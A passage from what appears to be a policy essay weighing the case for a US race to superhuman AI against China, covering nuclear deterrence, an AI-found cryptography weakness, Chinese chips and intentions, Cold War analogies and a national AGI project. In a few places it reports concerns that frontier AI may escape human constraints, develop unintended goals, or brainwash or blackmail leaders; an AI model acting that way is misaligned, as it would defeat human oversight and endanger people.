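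Fearon's best evidence is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not forced it to give up those weapons despite an enormous advantage in wealth and arms. Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

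This is a strong case against domination by conquest, because an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success, so a defender only has to create doubt. But the case has three weaknesses.

The defender needs time to respond. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that the target's speed of response would depend on its politics and organisations. A state can disconnect its networks and deploy decoys fairly quickly, but building a new submarine fleet takes many years. If the rival in the worked example waited until the leader had automated its research, the rival would have very little time and might not know which defences to build.

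Fearon also focuses mainly on one state's ability to invade another or coerce it over vital interests. He accepts that AI could help win smaller conflicts, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AI to make mass propaganda more effective. Nuclear weapons deter invasion but do little against propaganda or economic dependence. A state that leads in AI could use these to gain a great deal of power over a nuclear-armed rival, although probably not enough to impose its will on everything.

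Finally, Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He remarks that nuclear security might not then be among the five biggest problems. But such control over leaders would be the kind of domination that supporters of racing fear.

### Theft and slow adoption

The leader might also lose its lead, or fail to use it in time. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner's own account of weak security at American labs supports this. If a rival can steal the key ideas and the finished models, being second is much less dangerous than premise 1 implies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, seems to agree. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

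Theft is less useful when the leader is progressing quickly. If the leader's progress sped up tenfold, a stolen model that took a month to put to work would by then be behind by what used to be ten months of progress, so the thief would have to keep stealing. The thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen models. A leader with good security and far more computing power could therefore stay ahead, but it would need that security in place before its models became worth stealing.

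Slow adoption is a problem even for a leading state that keeps its secrets. Fearon imagines an AI that produces a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, and the armed forces would have to make thousands more before using the drones in battle. The people involved have conflicting interests and know things they do not share, and a better design solves neither problem.

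In the worked example, suppose the leader designs a missile shield at month six and takes two years to build it, finishing at month 30. The rival reaches the same design at month 12 and, if it can build as quickly, finishes its own shield at month 36. The leader's five-year lead in AI gives it a working shield six months before the rival. The rival has also had two years to watch the construction and prepare ways around the shield.

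Supporters can reply that AI and robots would speed up the building as well. That matters a lot, because it would shorten the rival's two years of warning. But it would not lengthen the six months unless the leader's factories were also faster than the rival's. The objection is weaker for a cyberattack, which needs no factory.

CNAS makes a broader version of this point. It argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes this might prove unworkable. CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

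- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over AI
- political effects that follow from the others

Only one of the five is military, and loss of control could reduce the leader's power. CNAS also divides the competition into four phases. Both states pursue AGI, then one is about to reach it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. Premise 1 depends on the third phase. In the worked example, this phase lasts six months, and the theft cuts it to five.

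The CNAS framework describes its method as "informed speculation" and is more useful as a list of possibilities than as evidence against premise 1. It also defines AGI as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, so someone could agree that a state would struggle to turn human-level AI into dominance and still think that superintelligence would do much of that work itself.

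### A real lead: the weaknesses in internet cryptography

A recent case is a small test of how a lead in AI turns into power. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses are mathematical, and they do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government before telling the public, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods.

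Three days earlier, US agencies had warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

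For a while, then, the American government and at least one ally knew about a weakness that their rivals may not have known about. A state in that position could try to read the communications of any country that relied on the affected algorithms. It might also be able to read old messages it had already copied, which better encryption can't protect. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI is good enough.

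This would be a great advantage in gathering intelligence, and perhaps in war, but it would fall far short of domination. The Allies read many German messages in the Second World War and still had to fight for years to win. Nothing public suggests that the weaknesses would let anyone disable a nuclear arsenal. Fearon suggests two protections for launch orders, encryption and printed tables of random codes. A mathematical flaw could defeat the encryption but not the tables, because random codes used only once have no mathematical pattern to exploit.

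The case gives more support to the idea of a rapid leap. The weaknesses had always existed, but human cryptographers trusted the affected systems until AI models helped expose the flaws. This is also a reason to be careful with arguments like Geist's, which rely on a problem staying too hard for any computer.

It is less clear how long such a lead lasts. Two companies made their discoveries separately in recent months, so neither can have been far ahead of the other. But both are American, so this doesn't show how far behind China is. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), Chinese models helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect information against future computers. These flaws were different and may have been easier to find, but Chinese models clearly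 have some of the same skills.

As Fearon would predict, a countermeasure already existed in the post-quantum standards, which Whitehouse said protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic. But replacing old encryption is slow. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by the middle of 2027, while the US government's deadline is 2030. Slow adoption usually counts against premise 1 because it delays the leader's weapons, but here it favours the leader because it leaves slower countries exposed for years after a remedy exists.

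The post-quantum standards may not be a perfect remedy either. Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on two of them on 30 November. The attack is not practical, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

The case also shows how hard it is to exploit such a lead in secret. The leader's own banks, companies and agencies may use the same algorithms as its rival, so it has to warn them or leave them exposed. A warning that wide also reaches the rival. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government's problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Any foreign government could read the NSA's call for faster upgrades, which eight large technology companies publicly backed. A state that cared only about spying would have kept quiet and risked someone else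 finding the same weakness.

### What evidence would settle the question

The claim about a rapid leap is easier to test. It is probably true if one country's AI systems automate research and its lead then widens month after month despite spying, and probably false if followers keep matching the leader's results within a few months even after research is largely automated. Observers would have to compare what the systems can do, because release dates are a poor guide when companies hold back their best models. The start of a leap may also be hard to identify. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that people may recognise superintelligence only gradually, and CNAS warns that the four phases it describes could blur together.

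Evidence about nuclear deterrence is harder to get, because the only conclusive test of a disarming strike is to carry one out. The best substitute would be exercises in which a country tested its most capable AI against its own forces. If the AI could repeatedly locate all the submarines and break into the command network, even after the defenders had prepared, premise 1 would look much stronger. Governments would almost certainly keep such results secret. Outsiders might notice nuclear states buying decoys or moving their submarines, but that would show only that those states feared a disarming strike.

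North Korea offers a more visible test. A state that could dominate China should find it easier to disarm North Korea. If a country years ahead in AI tried to force North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and failed, the version of premise 1 that the racing argument needs would be false. Success would be weaker evidence for the premise, because China's arsenal is much larger.

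## Is China racing to superhuman AI, and would it use it to dominate?

The United States has a reason to race for a lead that could let one state dominate the rest only if a rival might gain that lead first and would use it to dominate. Premise 2 is that both conditions hold for China. Whether it is true depends on what China can build, what its government is trying to build, and what that government would do with the result, and there is less evidence on each question than on the one before.

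### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that most of the experts Axios talks to agree on this figure, but admits that nobody has a solid way to measure the gap and that every new model resets the estimates. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman put the American lead at three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask.

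Chinese commentators tend to think the gap is closing. In an essay for the Chang'an Street Reading Club, Zhou Li (2026) points to Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

These comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, so the American lead is probably longer than public tests suggest. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but they have less computing power to train them.

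The earlier worked example also used a half-year lead, and in it a theft closed the gap permanently only if the follower had enough chips to keep up.

### Chips

China is much weaker in chips than in models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai in July. People there who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. One described them as "less than H100", referring to a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Chinese companies therefore still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China.

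Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by linking many of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips to work much like one computer. Graylin considers this expensive but workable for training models, and much less effective for making them cheap to run. Triolo thinks it could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it. Projections in the US Congress suggest that China will make a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, and Graylin's Chinese contacts thought that usable domestic machines for printing the most advanced chips were about five years away.

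The United States has both loosened and tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the decision partly by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, but progress over the following year disproved this. On 19 November 2026, a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

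*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to offshore chips. If that means progress at half the speed, a company half a year behind would be a full year behind after twelve months. It is too early to tell whether this will happen. If Chinese labs keep pace through 2027 without the offshore chips, chips matter less than both Moonshot and the US government believe.

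China's great advantage is electricity. VandeHei cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. If China solved its chip problem, it could probably build data centres faster than the United States.

### Borrowed progress

Some of China's progress may depend on distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

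An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI models has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, the half-year gap makes China look more capable than it is. A company that learns from the outputs of American models can follow them closely, but it can't overtake them this way, because once it catches up it has nothing better to copy. An American slowdown would then slow China as well, at least for a time. But if China copies a model that can do AI research, the copy could help Chinese labs keep advancing without American models. Test scores can't settle the dispute, because they don't show whether a model learned a skill from a rival's outputs or from its own developers'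 work.

China could plausibly reach superhuman AI first if American companies stopped developing it. If they keep up their present pace, China probably won't get there first unless it steals a finished system or finds a better method.

### What the Chinese government is trying to build

Kyle Chan, a technology researcher at Brookings, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders are convinced AI will transform the economy, and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but don't share the American fixation on AGI. Edelman agreed that the idea of a race is too simple, but thought competition was more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in the United States, where politicians use it more to justify policies they already want.

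China's official plans fit Chan's description. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous plan, and has a chapter on computing power. VandeHei describes the main goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The government's "AI+" programme, which promotes this kind of adoption, does not directly mention AGI, according to an essay on the site Personal Learnings. Xi Jinping also did not mention AGI when he addressed a special Politburo session on AI in 2025.

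When official documents seem to mention AGI, the meaning is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) sets out the evidence as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer points out that in 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The Skeptic replies that the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily soon explained it that way. The industry ministry then made it a funding priority alongside the metaverse, for projects with data centres of 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

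The Skeptic also notes that Baidu had to wait months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot. A government that thought a few months could decide the future would probably not have made its leading companies wait. The Believer's best evidence is more recent. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", and the head of DeepSeek met both Xi and the premier.

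ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, but said this assessment might change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public.

The Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, Graylin and colleagues report. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some that involve models and computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues had argued that the United States and China did not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The proposal weakens that argument slightly, but it exempts technology that is already public. No public evidence shows Beijing gathering its best researchers and chips into a single project.

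In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers took "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing down, and it criticises "individual countries" for turning AI into a security issue.

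State media had carried similar warnings before. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi argued that superintelligence might be hard to control and that safety should come first.

The *Qiushi* article makes it less convincing to explain China's apparent restraint by saying that its leaders have never taken superintelligence seriously. Leaders who do take it seriously might become more cautious, or might decide that they must not come second. So far, Chinese officials have mostly responded by calling for international cooperation and expanding AI adoption at home.

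The main evidence that China is racing is its state-funded research. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes leading state-funded institutes that pursue AGI by letting AI systems learn from real environments, with the Party's values built in. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes a state-driven plan that invests in large language models and several alternatives, some inspired by the brain. If one of these alternatives worked, comparing American and Chinese chips and language models would be misleading. But an institute can pursue AGI for decades without racing anyone, and the rapid progress of large models since these reports were published makes it less likely that another method will reach AGI first.

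### What Chinese companies want

Some founders of Chinese AI companies are much more ambitious than the government's official plans. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Our destination is AGI". Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Zhipu's Tang Jie wanted to "lead the world". Others were doubtful, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

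The ambitions have grown since. In January 2026 Tang convened the AGI-Next meeting, whose talks appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). By November, jacquesthibs reports, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Recursive self-improvement could produce an intelligence explosion, so some Chinese companies are now working towards more than better products.

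Chinese AI labs don't necessarily want what their American counterparts want. According to Graylin, they define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for pursuing it: wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry of all. jacquesthibs describes the labs as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

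Chinese companies also have less to spend. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $52.4 billion over three years for computing infrastructure, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. In June 2026 Chan cited estimates that American technology companies would spend a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

But the Party can direct private laboratories without owning them, so the Chinese government could end up controlling superhuman AI that it never set out to build. This is the best reason to take premise 2 seriously even without good evidence that the government is racing to build it.

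### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting geopolitical dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion, which Rendall and colleagues quote, concerns the claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate. It doesn't deny the much weaker claim that the two countries compete hard over AI.

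The public record largely supports him. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The prominent claims that it is racing come from American companies, officials and former employees of AI labs. OpenAI, for instance, said that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". This probably refers to a 2017 plan in which China's cabinet aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by that year. The plan came five years before ChatGPT, when Beijing's priorities were uses such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise calls the race a misleading narrative and contrasts China's development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

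*When the chips are down*, published in April 2026 by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite both works in arguing that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit this pattern well because they know more about the technology than the officials they advise, and a government that fears China is more likely to speed up their building permits and spare them regulation. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people in the industry probably believe what they say, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately.

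A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, though, and other companies have a motive to play down the race. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China benefits if Washington thinks there is no race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is a good reason to distrust the American account as evidence, but it can't show what Chinese leaders intend.

### Secret programmes and sudden changes of mind

Supporters of racing can reply that a secret Chinese programme wouldn't show up in any of this evidence. Its staff wouldn't discuss it with visitors at a conference in Shanghai, and official plans wouldn't mention it.

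A large programme would be hard to hide completely, because it would need many chips and a lot of power. It could hardly use the offshore data centres Chinese labs now rely on, since foreign companies run them. It would have to use Chinese chips, and according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, China had spread the more than one million AI chips it added in 2024 across many small clusters and left many of those underused. Gathering 100,000 chips in one place would leave traces in construction and electricity supply. But outsiders who saw a large computing centre would not know what ran on it, so China could hide a programme's purpose more easily than its size. It could also hide a better algorithm almost perfectly.

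Supporters can also reply that intentions change faster than a rival can respond. Beijing could order its companies to pool their researchers and chips within weeks, while a country that had held back would need years to build data centres and power plants. This is a serious point, but it applies less to the United States, whose companies are already building them. It also justifies only keeping a lead and watching closely, not racing, and an openly declared American project might itself change Beijing's intentions.

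If a lack of evidence is just what a secret programme would produce, as the reply about secrecy assumes, then no amount of Chinese restraint could count against the fear. Chinese planners could reason the same way about the United States.

### What China would do with superhuman AI

The Chinese leadership's clearest aim is to stay in power. VandeHei writes that the leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime, and that China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 of AI's use in "cognitive warfare against China". People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The Party would therefore probably use superhuman AI first to tighten its hold at home. That would be terrible for many people in China, but it would not mean dominating other countries.

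Taiwan is the most likely target abroad. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, so it would have a use for a large military advantage. An attack could also draw in the United States. Fear of such an attack requires only a mild version of premise 1, because conquering Taiwan would take far less power than dominating every other state.

There is much less evidence of a plan to dominate the world. In July 2026 Xi said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo performance, a line that Xinhua, the state news agency, emphasized. At the same time, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promises training and computing power to poorer countries. Graylin thinks China does intend to use the organization to compete, by setting standards and making members dependent on Chinese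 technology. This would give China influence, but members could still refuse China's requests.

Some Chinese strategists expect to win by patience. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di borrows Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside and believes America's "AI bubble" will burst. A strategist who thinks the American pursuit of superintelligence is a bubble has little reason to copy it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress".

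None of this shows how China would behave if it had a decisive advantage. A state without the power to dominate loses nothing by promising not to, and its aims may grow once it has that power. The evidence doesn't rule out the moderate chance of permanent tyranny that Aschenbrenner considers too great a risk. But premise 2 is that China *would* use its lead to dominate, not just that it might. If domination is only a possibility, it has to be weighed against other dangers, including those that racing creates.

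### The German atomic bomb

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The original Manhattan Project began with the same kind of fear about a rival.

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and its army soon started a research programme. Some Allied scientists thought the Germans might be ahead.

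But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. It handed the work back to civilian researchers, who never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Allies didn't know this, and the Manhattan Project went on to spend about $2 billion and employ more than 100,000 people at its peak.

In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and captured the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the leading German physicists. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The fear of a German bomb had lasted more than two years after Germany stopped trying to build one.

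Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remarking over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and did so in December. Most of his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers. The project continued, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

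The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, and no responsible government could have relied on Hitler failing to build one. Better intelligence later removed this original reason for the Manhattan Project, but nobody in charge treated that as a reason to stop. By then the project had money, staff and new purposes. A national AGI project could also continue after its original reason had gone, unless its founders decided beforehand what evidence about China would end it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission set no such condition when it recommended a national AGI project.

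### The missile gap

The missile gap was a mistaken belief about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more of them than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

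The agencies based these figures on the capacity of Soviet factories because they had few ways to count actual output. Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, gave some of the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. As coverage improved, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force from 50–100 launchers in June 1961 to 10–25 in September. The true number was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen missiles, so the gap was in its favour. It nevertheless kept building, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

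Parts of the case about China have the same weakness. China's electricity supply shows only what it could power, and a founder's talk of AGI may be partly meant for investors. A mistake about AI would also be harder to correct than one about launchers, which could be counted by satellite. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that current measures of its abilities are unreliable.

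### Two programmes that analysts underestimated

American analysts have also underestimated a rival's progress. On 1 July 1949 they judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could do so in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, less than two months after that estimate.

The analysts knew Stalin wanted a bomb, but they overestimated the obstacles. They thought a shortage of uranium ore would hold him back, much as American officials now expect a shortage of chips to hold China back. They also underestimated Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it closely. Analysts who judge China only by what it can develop on its own could repeat this mistake.

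The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example of what a government can hide. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work on them behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected this, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not understand the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

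The Soviet case is the strongest historical support for the reply about secrecy, and a reason not to rely on Xi's speeches. Laboratories and fermentation tanks have peaceful uses, as data centres do, so even a large programme can look innocent. But fear of what a rival was hiding also helped keep the Soviet programme going. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe it had ended.

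## Does getting there first require a government-led project?

Even if China has a secret programme, or starts an open one next year, the United States might beat it without a national AGI project. American companies built their present lead without one. Premise 3 is that the United States will still need a government-led project to reach superhuman AI first and keep it out of the rival's hands.

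Aschenbrenner defends this claim in *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that follows his case about China. He writes that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in technology, and that he thought the same about AGI until he worked at an AI lab. He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading labs would agree more or less voluntarily to merge, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thinks a joint venture would be enough, or contracts like those Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon, so the state wouldn't have to own any of it.

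He describes his main claim as a forecast that the government will take charge, whether or not that turns out well. The forecast doesn't support premise 3, because governments sometimes take over work that private companies could have finished. But his arguments that private companies would fail do bear on the premise.

### Keeping spies out

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft almost justifies a government project by itself. If Chinese intelligence made stealing an American lab's weights its top priority, he thinks a private company probably couldn't protect them. In his view, researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, would have to work in the sealed rooms that intelligence agencies use for secrets, and would have less freedom to leave their jobs. The data centres would also need physical protection, some of which only a government can supply.

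In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) give the most detailed evidence for this view. They run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from special forces operators to researchers at the leading labs. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's own employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies don't spy on American companies, but China does, so Beijing may know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest work.

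National security professionals have described how China could win the race to superintelligence even if it is behind. Once an American lab got close, China would copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the lab, and give the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. In that case, speeding up the American lab would mainly help China get superintelligence sooner.

A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the labs don't fix their security because a company that slowed down to do so would lose ground to competitors, while a company with bad security expects at most a mild punishment from the government. If so, the companies pay for good security but a theft would harm the whole country, which is a good reason for the government to step in. But it could do so by setting a security standard and helping companies pay to meet it, as it does with defence contractors, without deciding what the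 companies build.

Readers can't check much of this testimony because most witnesses are anonymous and the published text has redactions. The public cases are less dramatic but still worrying. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive customer data. Harris and Harris say that most labs have improved their security somewhat since 2024, though not enough.

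The government's record of keeping secrets is mixed. The Manhattan Project had fences, background checks and mail censors, but Klaus Fuchs still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the worldwide WannaCry attack. A government project would probably be harder to steal from than a company is today, but it might still fail to keep its secrets. Even delaying a theft would be useful, since a stolen model loses value quickly when the leader is advancing fast.

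Tighter security could also slow the work. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of America's frontier AI researchers. They treat this as a danger, because China is known to use people's family and financial ties to recruit sources. But strict vetting would exclude many of these researchers, and some might take their skills to China. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

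Some security weaknesses would remain whoever led the project. American data centres contain Chinese components, which Beijing could use for surveillance or sabotage, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Replacing these suppliers would take years. Harris and Harris warn that a national project that used existing parts would inherit the problem, so they want work on secure data centres to start at once. They also say the government could begin many of their recommended measures without a full national project. Their evidence therefore makes a strong case for government help with security, but a weaker one for government leadership.

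### Money, electricity and chips

Aschenbrenner wants the government to bring together the West's best scientists and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI). He also expects Congress to pay for much of the hardware.

Congress may not need to provide public money. American technology companies could spend a trillion dollars or more in 2027, according to estimates cited by Chan of Brookings, and investors have been willing to back the AI labs. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If investors lost patience before superhuman AI arrived, the case for public money would be much stronger.

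An important difference from the Manhattan Project is that AI companies already have customers who pay them to keep improving their product. There was no commercial market for plutonium in 1942, so no company would have built reactors to make it unless the government paid. Even with government funding, private firms did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

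A government can offer things that investors can't, such as federal land, faster permits and priority for scarce equipment. These would help, because communities across the United States oppose new data centres over electricity demand and utility costs (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). But the government can provide these things to private companies without telling them what to train.

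Getting competing companies to pool their chips would be much harder without the government. Each company would give up its main advantage over the others, and antitrust law might forbid the arrangement. Pooling therefore probably does require government leadership, although its benefit may be smaller than it looks.

### Who gives the orders

Aschenbrenner also thinks the government should lead because superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal instead. He thinks the head of a private lab might even be able to overthrow the US government. An employee could also misuse the system unnoticed, because the labs have few internal controls.

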